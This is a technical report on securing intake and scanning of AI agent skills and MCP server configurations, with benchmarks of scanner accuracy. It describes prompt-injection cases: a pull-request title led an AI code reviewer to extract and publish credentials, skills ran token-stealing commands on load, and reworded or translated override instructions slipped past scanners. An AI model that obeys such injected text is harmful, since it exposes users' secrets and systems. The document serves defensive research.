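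PyYAML, the usual YAML library for Python, loads aliases as references to the same object instead of copying it, so loading this header takes almost no time or memory. The header expands later, for example when the tool converts it to JSON for a report, so a test that only loads the header will miss the problem. The fields of a skill header are short pieces of text that don't need aliases, so a tool can simply reject aliases.

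A YAML file can also contain instructions to create objects, and an unsafe loader that follows them may call a function of the attacker's choice. PyYAML's safe loader creates only plain values such as text, numbers and lists, but it does not protect against alias expansion. Since version 6.0, PyYAML's general loading function has required the programmer to choose a loader, but the unsafe one is still available.

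Some header libraries go further and run code in the header itself. The JavaScript library gray-matter, which reads the headers of Markdown files such as SKILL.md, runs a header by default if the opening line marks it as JavaScript. The security firm Wiz explains this behaviour in an analysis of TinaCMS, a website editor that had the flaw until December 2025.

The converter md-to-pdf had tried to prevent this. According to Miggo, it blocked the code engine under one name, but gray-matter also accepted a second name. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65108* (2025) records that this allowed code execution on the computer doing the conversion. Version 5.2.5 of md-to-pdf fixed the flaw. In July 2026 it appeared again in Microsoft's Prompty, a tool for loading prompt files. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53597* (2026) gives it a severity of 8.8 and lists a fix in version 2.0.0-beta.3.

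None of these three programs is a skill scanner, but a programmer writing one in JavaScript could easily choose gray-matter, and the scanner would then run code that a stranger had put at the top of a skill file. The md-to-pdf case is a good argument for permitting only YAML, since a list of forbidden engines has to include every name the library recognises.

### Rules and source code that exhaust the tool

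Many scanning rules are regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. Most common engines for them use backtracking, which means that if one way of matching fails, the engine goes back and tries another.

The pattern ^(a+)+$ matches a line made up of one or more groups, each containing one or more letters a. Given "aaaa!", the regex engine can put all four letters in one group, but it then fails at the exclamation mark. It goes on to try 3+1, 2+2, 1+3, 2+1+1, 1+2+1, 1+1+2 and 1+1+1+1, which all fail for the same reason. Four letters can be grouped in eight ways, and n letters in 2^(n−1) ways. At 100 million attempts per second, trying every grouping takes about five seconds for 30 letters, an hour and a half for 40, and about 65 days for 50.

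The pattern ^a+$ matches the same lines but can match each one in only one way, so careful rewriting solves this case. The problem is harder to spot in a long rule, and an attacker who can download the scanner has plenty of time to look for it. Engines such as Google's RE2 avoid backtracking and guarantee that matching time grows at most in proportion to the text's length, though they don't support every kind of pattern. Python's standard engine has no time limit, so a tool that uses it should match rules in a separate process that it can stop.

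Deeply nested source code, such as thousands of brackets inside each other, can make a parser fail. Parsers often handle each level of nesting by calling themselves again, and each call uses some of the stack, a limited area of memory. When the stack runs out, the program may report an error or crash. Python's documentation warns that complex enough input can crash the interpreter while it builds a syntax tree.

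NVIDIA's *SkillSpector v2.5.3* builds syntax trees from submitted scripts and lets several checks share one tree to avoid repeated work. A script that defeats the parser could therefore leave all of those checks with nothing to examine. The tool has to treat a file as unanalysed after a crash or parsing error.

### Documents and images

Supporting more file types helps a scanner find hostile content, but each new type needs another parser, which gives attackers more code to target. Cisco's scanner uses separate libraries to identify file types, look for risky structures in PDFs and find macros (small programs) in Office documents. It fully supported only Python and Bash scripts until Trail of Bits, after testing it, contributed full support for JavaScript and TypeScript.

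Document and image decoders are particularly risky when written in languages such as C, where a mistake in handling memory can let an attacker use a file to take over the program. In 2023, a flaw in libwebp, a library for decoding a common image format, affected web browsers and many other programs, including Python's main image library, and attackers were already exploiting it. Commercial scanners also have to fix such flaws. OPSWAT's *Archive Module release notes* show that in September 2026 the company updated its copy of the 7-Zip library because of reported vulnerabilities and fixed a crash on email files.

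A skill scanner's best option is often to refuse the file, since a tool that rejects PDFs, for example, doesn't need a PDF decoder that an attacker could exploit. If a tool does have to read documents or images, it should decode them in an isolated process with no access to anything valuable.

### When the tool and the agent read different things

Parser disagreement occurs when two programs interpret the same file differently. An attacker can use it to make the analysis tool extract harmless content from a file while the agent extracts malicious content. The attack causes no crash and can work even if the tool examines every byte.

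Different programs can read the same archive differently, which an attacker can exploit. A ZIP file describes each file twice, once beside the file and once in a directory at the end, and the two descriptions can differ. It can also contain two files with the same name, and one program may keep the first while another keeps the last. According to safezip, Python's ZIP module cuts off a file name at a null character, so the analysis tool may get a different name than another program does. If two names differ only in capitalization, a Linux server will unpack two files, but on most Macs and Windows computers the second will overwrite the first.

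This kind of disagreement has created vulnerabilities in commercial products. Cisco reports that its Secure Web Appliance, which filters companies' web traffic, mishandled certain archives, so a user could download malware that it should have blocked.

Headers have the same weakness. YAML forbids duplicate fields, but PyYAML accepts them and keeps the last value. If the scanner uses PyYAML and the agent's parser keeps the first value, the agent could receive a different description from the one the scanner checked.

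In one Trail of Bits test skill, SKILL.md pointed the agent to a .docx document for its instructions. A .docx document is a ZIP archive of smaller files, and this one also held a malicious script. Scanners that matched text patterns reliably missed it, and so did some model reviewers. Another test skill exploited a mismatch between Python source and its compiled copy. Cisco's scanner now compares the two, and NVIDIA's reports any compiled Python as a high-severity finding.

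A scanner that treats SKILL.md as plain prose can miss commands that the agent's own software will run. Mint Security notes that in Claude Code, ordinary software processes a skill before the model reads it. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* adds that this software recognises a special notation in the instructions and runs the command inside it as soon as the skill loads. The model can't stop the command because it hasn't seen the skill yet.

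One possible fix is for the tool to use the same parser as the agent. That works for a company that uses a single agent, but many agents support skills, and their parsers differ. A marketplace is better off rejecting anything ambiguous, such as duplicate names and fields or conflicting descriptions. It can then build a new archive from the files the tool read and distribute only that. Users never receive the original archive, so it doesn't matter how their software would have interpreted it.

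Tolerant scanners make disagreement more likely. According to PyPI's *Security scanner for Agent Skills packages*, Cisco's scanner has a lenient mode that accepts malformed skills. This is useful for studying everything in a marketplace, but less suitable for deciding what people may install. Skipping invalid skills is riskier still, because an agent that accepts a header or folder layout the scanner does not could load a skill that nobody has scanned. Palo Alto Networks' service doesn't scan folders without a valid SKILL.md, and JFrog's *Scanning AI Agent Skills* describes a service that recognises a skill by a SKILL.md file at the top of the archive. An invalid skill should therefore fail the check.

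### A safe intake procedure

The order of the steps matters, because each one protects those after it.

1. Limit size and number. Reject a download that is too large before opening it. While unpacking, count files, bytes and levels of nesting, and stop the whole analysis if any count exceeds its limit.
2. Accept only listed file types. For most skills, Markdown, plain text, a few data formats and source code in languages that the tool can read are enough. Check the contents as well as the ending of the name, because the author chooses the name.
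3. Check where each path really leads. Unpack into a new, empty folder, work out the final location of every file before writing it, and reject any that falls outside. Reject null characters and names that would collide on another operating system. Apply the same check to paths in headers and settings.
4. Refuse links of both kinds, along with pipes and device files. With Git, turn off the creation of links and don't fetch submodules.
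5. Validate the format strictly. Require a SKILL.md with a short header, known fields and values of the expected type. Reject duplicate fields and aliases.
6. Use safe loaders, which create plain values and never run code. With a library like gray-matter, permit YAML and nothing else.
7. Give each file its own time and memory limits. Parse it in a separate process without passwords or network access, and if the process exceeds a limit, stop it and record the file as unread.
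8. Before releasing the tool and after every change to it, test the intake code by fuzzing, which means feeding it large numbers of malformed files automatically.

Fuzzing usually looks for crashes, but tests of an intake system should also check that no file appears outside the working folder and that every file in the package is recorded as read or unread. The tester can find disagreements between the scanner and the agent's own loader by giving both the same malformed skills and comparing the results. Testers should also turn each known attack into a permanent test, as OpenClaw did with the link in its destination folder.

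The first four steps take little effort and apply to almost any package. They would have stopped most of the archive and link attacks described above, but they do nothing about a skill whose harm lies in its wording. Trail of Bits makes the same point about the strict format mode it contributed to Cisco's scanner. That mode rejects the skill with compiled Python, but Trail of Bits' persuasive configuration skill fully meets the specification.

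### Honest skills that a strict format excludes

ClawHub accepts only certain file types and no binaries or archives. Trail of Bits thinks this greatly reduces the available attacks without meaningfully limiting what skills can do. That is probably true of the typical skill, which consists of instructions and perhaps a few scripts, but the restriction will cause difficulty for some honest authors.

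A skill that fills in a company's Word template can't include the template, because a .docx file is an archive. The same rule affects skills that come with spreadsheets, compressed sample data or compiled programs. If the list also excludes images and fonts, it rules out many design skills. Authors who use links to share reference files between skills in one repository would have to copy the files instead. Claude Code also recognises header fields that the public specification doesn't define, such as one that prevents the model from starting a skill by itself. A validator that allows only the specification's fields would reject skills that use them.

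Refusing a file type can also lead skill developers to use less transparent methods. If the template can't go in the package, the skill might download it from a website, with all the risks of remote content. Legitimate code can also resemble malware. Trail of Bits found that Anthropic's own Office skills include a script that can compile a small library from C code stored as text in a Python file and then load it into another program, apparently to get around a restriction in Anthropic's sandbox. Malware often loads its code into other programs too, but a format check would pass this script because it contains no forbidden file type.

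A marketplace could apply the strict format by default and send exceptions to a slower review that uses isolated decoders and a human reviewer. A company can be stricter, since it can ask its own staff to convert a template or copy a shared file. Rejecting unusual packages would bias a researcher's sample, so a researcher needs to keep them as a separate category in the results.

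## Network and local file access during analysis

A tool can run an attacker's command or leak a private file even if its unpacking and parsing code has no bugs. Many natural ways to inspect an extension involve starting its programs, opening its folder or following its links, all of which the extension's author chose.

### Listing a server's tools means starting it

As the release-notes example showed, a scanner has to run a command that the extension's author wrote before it can get a local MCP server's list of tools. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) requires the client to launch the local server and then exchange messages with it through standard input and output. The launch command comes from a configuration file.

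Snyk's Agent Scan used to run commands from the configurations it scanned without telling the user. Santilli's *Execute First, Ask Never* describes a test of version 0.4.3 with a configuration whose command sent the names of the computer, the user and the current folder to a listening program. Agent Scan ran the command without showing it, asking for consent or restricting it. It also hid the server's output by default, so the user saw only an error about the server failing to start.

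Santilli, who had worked at Snyk for four years, reported this in February 2026. Snyk closed the report on 15 April as an accepted risk, comparing Agent Scan to its general command-line scanner, which runs a project's build tools to find its dependencies. Santilli replied that people use Agent Scan to decide whether a configuration is safe to run, so running the configuration first defeats the purpose. This objection seems right, at least for configurations from strangers. Snyk reopened the report the next day and promised a consent prompt, visible server output and clearer documentation.

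Snyk had added the consent prompt by version 0.5.0 and later advised using a sandbox. Snyk says that in later versions, Agent Scan also prompts the user before contacting a remote server. Background scans have no user to prompt, so they contact remote servers automatically, but they don't start local ones unless the operator overrides this.

*The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, by the software security firm OX Security, blames the Model Context Protocol (MCP) itself. The firm placed a test entry in 9 of 11 MCP registries and asked Anthropic, which created the protocol, to change the design. Anthropic declined, saying that the behaviour is expected and that developers are responsible for checking the input. Whoever is right, people who build analysis tools can't wait for the protocol to change and should treat a server configuration as a program.

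MCPJam Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers, had a similar problem. According to OSV's *GHSA-232v-j27c-5pp6* (2026), a crafted web request could make it install an MCP server and so run an attacker's code. OSV rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10, and version 1.4.3 fixed it.

The alternative is to read the configuration and never start the server. In *Snyk scans your MCP servers by running them*, Chak argues for this approach on behalf of Bawbel, a rival scanner that uses it. Chak concedes that Bawbel would pass a server that looks clean but contacts an outside address once it is running, and says that Snyk's scanner, Agent Scan, would flag it. It is doubtful that Agent Scan would, since a malicious server can give it harmless-looking tool descriptions. Starting a server only to list its tools therefore carries a large risk and yields fairly little information.

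### Opening the folder in an editor or agent

Analysts often open an extension's folder in a code editor or coding agent to inspect it. Many of these programs read settings from the folder, and some settings can make the program run commands.

In August 2026, attackers used project settings files to spread Shai-Hulud, a worm that steals developers' credentials and uses them to infect more projects. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* (2026) describes an entry in the official MCP Registry for a cryptocurrency security server. The entry's software package was clean, but the linked source repository contained infected settings files for Claude Code and the editor VS Code. Opening the repository in either program started the malware. An analyst whose scanner found nothing in the package could still have lost their credentials by opening the source code in one of these programs. Five repositories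 with infected settings were still online five days after the outbreak began.

Many programs first ask whether the user trusts the folder, but this protection has had gaps. Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (2025) reports that Cursor, an AI code editor, came with the trust check switched off, so a project's tasks could run as soon as somebody opened the folder. Claude Code's check came too late. Donenfeld and Vanunu's *Caught in the Hook* (2026) showed that a project's settings could approve the project's own MCP servers, whose commands then ran before the user could read the question. Another setting redirected Claude Code's requests to an address the attacker chose, exposing the user's Anthropic access key. Anthropic had fixed both flaws by the end of 2025.

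Even when a trust check works properly, the user has very little information on which to decide. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) examined what happens after the user approves. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, started the project's MCP servers immediately. In Claude Code, the project's settings could change which program ran when Claude Code called Git. Neither required a response from the model or approval of a command. Datadog points out that a reviewer has to find every such hiding place because an attacker needs only one, and advises people to open unfamiliar projects only in a disposable environment without credentials.

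Claude Code can run commands embedded in a skill as the skill loads. Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) tested this with a skill found in public use that sent the user's GitHub access token to a website. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the theft and refused. In a modified version, similar commands ran on loading and had already finished by the time the model announced that it would not execute the skill. Companies can turn this feature off in Claude Code's managed settings.

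Anyone who uses a coding agent as a reviewer should therefore have it read the submitted skill as a file and never load it as a skill. This takes care, because Claude Code looks for skills in nested project folders as well as at the top level. Having a small program extract the text and pass it to the model is safer, because the agent then never opens the folder.

### Requests that the content provokes

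An extension can also cause network requests even if none of its code runs. If the analysis tool looks up a skill's dependencies, follows its links or contacts its remote MCP server, the skill's author chooses where those requests go.

A tool that works out the full set of dependencies may execute untrusted code, because some Python packages have to run a build script before an installer can tell what else they need. Reading the declared names and comparing them with a local database avoids this but misses dependencies of dependencies.

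Links in an extension can point to addresses inside the analyst's own network. An analysis tool on a company server can often reach internal websites and databases that outsiders can't. On a rented cloud machine, it can usually also reach the metadata service, which answers requests from that machine and may provide temporary access keys. If the tool follows a link to one of these addresses, it makes the request on the attacker's behalf. This is known as server-side request forgery.

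Blocking a list of forbidden addresses gives only partial protection. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes two common ways around such a list. An ordinary-looking link can redirect to an internal address. An attacker can also use a domain name that leads to a public address when the tool checks it and to an internal one moments later when the tool connects. This second method is called DNS rebinding, after the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into addresses. Miggo's *CVE-2026-30858* records a case in which DNS rebinding let users of an agent with web search reach internal services.

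Agent Scan refuses known metadata addresses and doesn't follow redirects, but Snyk acknowledges that the scanner looks up the hostname again when it connects, which leaves time for DNS rebinding. The scanner also allows private addresses, because many companies run internal MCP servers. That is reasonable for a company checking its own configuration, but the reason doesn't apply to a marketplace that accepts submissions from strangers.

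A request can help an attacker even if it reaches nothing valuable. If an extension contains a link that appears nowhere else, the author learns from any visit to it that somebody is examining the extension, roughly when, and from what network address. The author may then be able to recognise the scanner on later visits and show it a harmless page. Looking up a unique domain name can reveal almost as much, since the domain's owner usually runs the server that answers.

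DNS can also deliver content. According to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk*, Mozilla's 0DIN team built a demonstration repository with no obviously malicious code. When Claude Code followed the routine setup steps, it fetched harmful code through DNS and ran it. Blocking web traffic but leaving DNS open would therefore still let an attacker communicate with code running on the machine.

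### Reviewers that can read files and send requests

Models that review extensions sometimes have tools for reading files, running commands or visiting web pages. These tools are useful for large extensions, but text inside an extension can lead the model to misuse them. To steal a secret, such as a password file, an attacker must get the model to read it and then send it somewhere the attacker can see.

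In April 2026, researchers demonstrated this on Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks proposed code changes on GitHub. SecurityWeek reports that a specially written title on a proposed change led the reviewer to run commands, extract credentials and publish them as a security finding or a log entry. According to ThreatCluster, which reposted the researchers' account, the reviewer ran without restrictions on its tools and inherited all the environment variables of the program that started it. The attacker needed no outside server because the reviewer's output contained the stolen credentials.

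What an attacker can achieve depends mostly on the reviewer's access.

| The reviewer can use | Likely worst result |
| --- | --- |
| Only the extension's text | A wrong verdict or a misleading summary |
| Local files, but no network | A secret in the report |
| The network, but no local files | A request that reveals the scan or reaches an internal service |
| Both | A local secret in the attacker's hands |

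To steal secrets through a reviewer, an attacker needs it to read them and send them out. Blocking either step prevents the theft, but both are harder to block than they look. A reviewer without file access can still get a secret from the cloud metadata service if its web tool can reach that service. Cutting off the network doesn't help if the attacker can read the reviewer's report, as anyone can on a public marketplace.

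Operators should usually focus on removing secrets rather than blocking output. A reviewer never needs passwords or cloud keys to judge a skill, so removing them doesn't impair the review, but the reviewer always has to produce some output. A company that wants a skill reviewed alongside its private source code can't remove everything confidential, so it should give that reviewer no network access and limit who can see the report.

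### Private material that the tool uploads

Analysis can expose private data even without an attacker. Many scanners send what they read to a vendor or model provider, which may be a serious problem for a skill that a company wrote for its own staff, though it matters little for one already on a public marketplace.

Agent Scan sends skill content, server configurations, tool descriptions and details of the user's agents to Snyk for analysis. Snyk says the tool first removes secrets from configuration values and text. This should catch most passwords, but a skill for handling refunds might also state the company's approval limits and name its internal systems. Software that looks for secrets has no obvious way to recognise those details as sensitive.

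The scan can also cover more than the user intended. When Santilli ran version 0.4.3 without naming a file, it found the configuration for Cursor. Without asking, it then started the servers listed there and sent their tool descriptions to Snyk's analysis service. At about the same time, Snyk documented the sharing and offered a way to opt out of a persistent anonymous ID attached to each user's scans. Santilli argues that a note in the documentation isn't consent, and that a tool should announce every upload before making it.

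A company analysing private skills can start with rule-based checks that run locally, and send text to an outside model only after someone approves the upload. It may also be able to run a model on its own machines. A fingerprint lookup reveals much less than an upload, but is of little use for a skill that has never left the company.

### No execution and no network by default

The simplest control is to run nothing at intake. The analyser should read server declarations, hooks and project settings as text and list every command it finds. It should not start servers, install dependencies or open the folder in an editor. Its report can then give the launch command for each server and state that the server's tools are unknown.

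The process that reads the extension should also have no network access by default, and that includes DNS. If the extension has links worth examining, a separate program, the fetcher, can collect them in advance:

1. Fixed code extracts the links from the extension before any model reads it. The fetcher accepts only links on this list. Otherwise, an injected instruction could make the model compose a new link with a secret inside it.
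2. The fetcher accepts only ordinary web addresses, preferably encrypted ones.
3. It looks up the domain name once and checks every address that comes back. It refuses private addresses, the machine's own address and metadata services. Model Context Protocol guidance advises developers to avoid writing this check by hand, because attackers can write the same address in several unusual ways.
4. It connects to the address it has just checked, without looking up the name again. This closes the gap that DNS rebinding exploits.
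5. It refuses redirects, or repeats the checks for each one.
6. It sends no passwords or cookies, and stops when it reaches a limit on size or time.
7. It stores the content it received, along with the link, the time and a fingerprint. The other stages read only this stored copy.

The fetcher should run on a machine that has no route to the internal network, so that an error in the address check does little harm. The guidance also suggests sending requests through a proxy that blocks internal destinations. Neither measure hides the fetch from the page's owner, who could show the tool a harmless version of the page. Fetching the page again later from an unrelated address can expose some of these attempts.

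### Credentials and consent

The process that reads an extension should hold no credentials. Programs usually inherit environment variables from whatever started them, so the operator has to clear these and pass on only the harmless ones. If the tool needs a key for a model service, a separate program can add the key to each request and send the request to one fixed address. This prevents settings inside the extension from redirecting the key, which was possible in Claude Code before Anthropic fixed it.

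Analysts sometimes have to start a server. Model Context Protocol guidance requires programs with one-click server installation to show the full, exact command and get the user's approval before running it. Analysis tools should do the same for every command. If a configuration lists ten servers, Santilli would accept a single confirmation, as long as the user sees all ten commands.

Even the exact command may reveal very little, because it might only start a script called `server.py`. The user has then approved the file name but not the code inside. Datadog Security Labs found this limitation in how Codex approves hooks. Codex asks again if a hook's definition changes, but doesn't check the scripts that the definition refers to. An analysis tool can fix this by tying each approval to a fingerprint of all the extension's files and asking again when any of them changes.

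Environment variables raise a similar problem. Agent Scan hides their values in its consent prompt, which is sensible for the user's own passwords. But Datadog's Git test worked by changing an environment variable, so a hidden value could determine what a command runs. When a configuration comes from a stranger, the prompt should show the values it supplies and hide only those from the user's own machine.

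Few users can judge an unfamiliar command even when they see all of it, so asking for their consent is a poor substitute for isolating the command. Asking makes more sense when the command will run inside a sandbox than when it will run directly on a laptop.

### What analysis loses without a network

An offline tool can't read linked pages, list a remote MCP server's tools or check whether a package is new to a public registry. It also can't learn much about many local servers, because their launch commands often download a package and run it immediately. In such cases, the extension contains little more than the package's name, and the server won't start without a connection. The fetcher can download the package without installing it, and the tool can then analyse it as part of the extension. The Shai-Hulud case suggests also fetching the source repository, since its contents may differ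 from the package's.

The 0DIN demonstration is harder to detect offline because the harmful code wasn't in any of the files. An offline tool could still report that the setup steps fetch and run code, but it couldn't determine whether that code is malicious. The finding may be enough for a marketplace to ask the publisher to include the fetched code in the package. A developer who needs the skill that day is more likely to try it in a sandbox.

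If the fetcher stores every page and package once, researchers lose less by working offline, and another team can repeat the analysis on the same data after the originals have changed or disappeared. Remote MCP servers are the exception, because the fetcher can store the list of tools a server offered on a particular day but not the server's code.

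## What rule-based scanning covers, and how often it is wrong

An offline analysis depends mainly on fixed rules that search an extension's files for signs of harm. Rules are fast and repeatable, and a persuasive explanation in SKILL.md has no effect on them. But they miss many attacks that the rule writers didn't foresee, and they flag many harmless skills. Published error rates vary widely with the skills tested.

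### Four kinds of rule

Suppose that the script in the release-notes skill also steals passwords. Four kinds of rule might catch it.

Pattern rules look for particular text, usually with regular expressions. One might search SKILL.md for phrases that tell an agent to ignore its instructions, and another might search every file for commands that download a program and immediately run it. NVIDIA rates both as high severity in SkillSpector. Pattern rules work on any text file, but they can't distinguish a hostile instruction from a warning that quotes it.

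Signature rules match malware that somebody has already studied. Scanners often write them in YARA, a notation for describing a file by the text and bytes it contains. SkillSpector has YARA rules for known malware, cryptocurrency miners and hacking tools, among others. Signatures seldom cause false alarms, but they miss new malware. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that VirusTotal, which relies heavily on signatures, flagged 4 of 4,000 harmless skills but caught only 21.6% of the malicious ones.

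Syntax-tree rules examine the structure of a script's code without running it. SkillSpector, for example, reports a critical finding if a Python script contains a call to `exec`, which runs text as code. Syntax-tree rules need a parser for each programming language.

Taint rules mark a value as sensitive if the script reads it from a source such as a password file, and also mark everything the script computes from it. If a marked value reaches a network request, the scanner reports a possible theft. In the release-notes script, a taint rule connects three steps that might each look ordinary: reading a password, adding it to some text and sending that text.

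Cisco's scanner uses all four. According to Cisco's *Architecture*, a default run applies text patterns and YARA signatures, compares compiled Python with its source, and traces data through shell commands. Syntax-tree and data-flow analysis of scripts is optional and off by default.

### Where the rules stop

A sentence in SKILL.md can tell an agent to read a password file and send it to a website, using tools the agent already has. Syntax-tree and taint rules have no script to examine, so only a pattern rule could catch the sentence, and the attacker can phrase it in many ways. Guo and colleagues found that Cisco's rules caught 46.9% of attacks in code but only 18.7% of attacks written as instructions.

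Scanners can also miss content because of its language or format. SkillSpector may miss patterns in languages other than English, and it can't read text in images or analyse compiled or encrypted code. Its syntax-tree rules cover only Python. Adversa AI found that none of the eight scanners it examined could read text in an image, or decode an arbitrary block of encoded text and apply all its rules to the result.

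Sometimes the scanner never reads the harmful file, or reads only part of it. In June 2026, Trail of Bits reported that Cisco's scanner ignored hidden files and checked only the files that SKILL.md mentioned, not the whole folder. ClawHub's own scanner truncated a very long file and missed the malicious part. Adversa AI later found that three other scanners handled overlong files correctly. It also found that HackMyAgent applied its attack rules only to skill documents and never to the scripts beside them. Another scanner, claude-skill-antivirus, read every file in a ZIP archive but only SKILL.md in a local folder.

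Even scanning all of a skill's contents can't reveal which commands an agent will improvise. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) had an agent follow 39 real skills in a sandbox and recorded the 144 commands it ran. Only two appeared word for word in the skills' documentation, and 34.7% were of a kind that appeared in none of the skill's code blocks. They tested only one agent and work for a company that makes software for controlling agents' actions, but the result is plausible because instructions like "set up the project" leave the choice of commands to the agent.

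### Blind spots and successful disguises

Adversa AI's July 2026 survey is useful mainly because it included a control. The company scanned most attacks twice, once in plain form and once disguised. If a scanner catches the plain version but misses the disguised one, the disguise caused the miss. If it misses both, the scanner fails to detect that kind of attack even without a disguise.

Adversa AI tested seven scanners against eleven kinds of attack, which gives 77 results. (It tested the eighth scanner separately because that one relies entirely on a language model.) The scanners caught the attack in 25 cases, missed it because of the disguise in 18, and caught only some disguised versions in 7. In the other 27, they missed the attack even when it was not disguised.

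The 27 blind results are less serious than they first appear, because 20 of them come from two scanners. Eleven are from Mondoo's skillcheck, which can detect nothing without its online database. Nine are from Cisco's scanner, which missed plain prose instructions to download and run a program or to steal a password. Most of the disguised attacks were variations on these two. The other five scanners account for the remaining seven blind results.

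Rules in five scanners caught a plain attempt to override the agent's instructions, but a reworded version and a Spanish translation got past all five.

Adversa AI's researchers read the scanners' source code and predicted each result before running them, and they were wrong in 53 of the 77 cases. In 21 of those, the scanner caught an attack they had expected it to miss. Many of these were SkillSpector results in which a rule matched some other suspicious part of the command, and a variant without that part got through. In 27 cases, the researchers had predicted a catch or a successful disguise, but the scanner did not detect the attack at all. In the other five, they expected partial detection and found none. A vendor's list of rules is therefore weak evidence of what its scanner detects.

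The survey's results describe only the rules in products such as SkillSpector and Cisco's scanner, because Adversa AI switched off the optional model stages, which need an access key. Adversa AI says most automated builds run the tools this way. It also builds a competing scanner, so it benefits if these tools look bad, though it published its method and some poor results for its own product.

### A million skills and 250 attacks

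PromptArmor's *1 Million Malicious Skills* describes a much larger test of a single tool, the security scan built into Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. PromptArmor collected 1,046,565 different skills from six marketplaces and planted an attack in each. The scan caught 10.7% of the attacks, and only 0.4% after PromptArmor disguised them. It missed every attack written in prose, even without a disguise.

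This test is less thorough than the number of skills makes it look. PromptArmor started with a set of 250 attacks and expanded it to about 5,000 by changing details such as web addresses, so the scan mostly faced repeats. The 0.4% is also odd, because the scan had flagged 3.8% of the skills before PromptArmor altered them. Perhaps PromptArmor counted only alerts about the planted attack, or perhaps the disguise also changed the original text.

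PromptArmor sells a service for vetting skills, and it tested only the rules in Microsoft's process, which also has an agent try out the skill. Still, other researchers have found similar weaknesses. Ji and colleagues report that after they repackaged 1,613 real malicious skills, each of the eight scanners they tested let through more than 90% of them.

### Error rates on one benchmark

A fair test of a scanner has to count false alarms, because a scanner could catch every attack by flagging every skill. Guo and colleagues built MalSkillBench for this purpose, with 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. A program generated most of the malicious skills, and the team kept only those whose attack worked when an agent ran them in a sandbox. Another 703 came from public sources.

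Adversa AI ran seven scanners on a copy with 3,797 malicious skills, again without model stages. In the table, recall is the share of malicious skills that a scanner flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless skills that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged skills that are malicious.

| Scanner | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagging everything | 0.487 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
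| skill-security-scan | 0.490 | 0.631 | 0.624 |
| claude-skill-antivirus | 0.516 | 0.580 | 0.520 |
| SkillSpector | 0.666 | 0.438 | 0.209 |
| HackMyAgent | 0.477 | 0.421 | 0.438 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 0.784 | 0.330 | 0.086 |
| ai-skill-scanner | 0.516 | 0.281 | 0.250 |
| skillcheck (offline) | none | 0.000 | 0.000 |

An alert is evidence that a skill is malicious only if the scanner flags malicious skills more often than harmless ones. skill-security-scan flagged both at almost the same rate, so its alerts are very weak evidence. HackMyAgent flagged harmless skills slightly more often than malicious ones. Only SkillSpector and Cisco's scanner flagged malicious skills clearly more often, and both missed more than half of them.

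Adversa AI points out that no scanner in the table has a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, than simply flagging every skill would. That comparison is a little unfair, because F1 does not count harmless skills that are correctly passed, and about half of this benchmark is malicious.

About 13% of the benchmark's malicious samples are empty folders, so even a perfect scanner could reach a recall of only 0.870. Cisco's recall would be about 0.38 on the samples that have any content. Of the 4,000 harmless skills, 3,878 include a metadata file that none of the malicious ones have, which could help a scanner that reads the file. Adversa AI discovered this after its measurements and did not repeat them. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found only 3,430 distinct skills among the benchmark's 3,944 malicious ones.

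### How the choice of test changes the ranking

Guo and colleagues found that Cisco's rules had a recall of 35.6% and falsely flagged 9.6% of harmless skills, which is close to Adversa AI's results. But for what appears to be the same skill-security-scan tool, they report a recall of 8.7%, compared with Adversa AI's 63.1%. The two teams probably used different criteria for deciding which findings count as a malicious verdict. An alert from this tool was weak evidence of malice in both tests. In Guo and colleagues' test, it flagged 21.5% of the harmless skills.

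The type of attack matters even more. Two accounts had published 81% of the 703 skills from public sources, and most of those skills delivered malware in similar ways. On these skills alone, VirusTotal's recall was 87.9%, about four times its result on the full benchmark. The higher figure is more relevant to a marketplace that mainly wants to stop mass campaigns, and the lower one to a company that expects an attack written specifically for it.

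A benchmark's harmless samples can also make a scanner look more accurate than it is. HackMyAgent ranked first on a public leaderboard with a false positive rate of about 1.2%, but on MalSkillBench it flagged 43.8% of the harmless skills. Adversa AI explains that the leaderboard's harmless samples are mostly short settings files and brief texts. Real skills are often long documents that mention passwords, web addresses and sending data, because they are built to connect to online services.

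Wang and colleagues combined skills from several public collections and tested detectors on three collections they had set aside. Cisco's scanner caught 2.5% of the malicious skills and SkillSpector caught none, both with very few false alarms. SkillFortify caught 25.3% but also flagged 49.9% of the harmless skills. The tests included the skills' instructions but not their scripts, so they mostly show how poorly the rules work on prose.

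Machine-learning classifiers trained on the words in a skill have also flagged many harmless skills. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier that did well on familiar collections. On the three it hadn't seen, it caught 95.6% of malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of harmless ones. Adversa AI's similar classifier flagged 3,748 of 3,975 harmless files (94%) in an unfamiliar collection, apparently because it had learned the writing style of its training examples.

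### What an alert means when malicious skills are rare

Malicious skills make up a much smaller share of a marketplace than of a benchmark. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) confirmed 627 malicious skills among 66,157 on ClawHub, or 0.95%. The study checked only the skills that its own tool had flagged, so the true share may be higher. The following estimate assumes a share of 1% and applies Cisco's error rates from the table to 10,000 skills.

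- 100 skills are malicious. The scanner flags 0.330 × 100 = 33 of them.
- 9,900 skills are harmless. The scanner flags 0.086 × 9,900 ≈ 851 of them.
- The scanner therefore raises 884 alerts, and 33 ÷ 884 ≈ 4% of them are real.

On the benchmark, 78% of the same scanner's alerts were correct. The only difference is the mix of skills it scans. At 500 uploads a day, the rate ClawHub reached in February, the scanner would produce about 44 alerts a day, of which one or two would be real.

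A pass from this scanner is not very informative either. It would pass about 9,116 skills, 67 of them malicious, so a passed skill has about a 0.7% chance of being malicious, compared with 1% before the scan.

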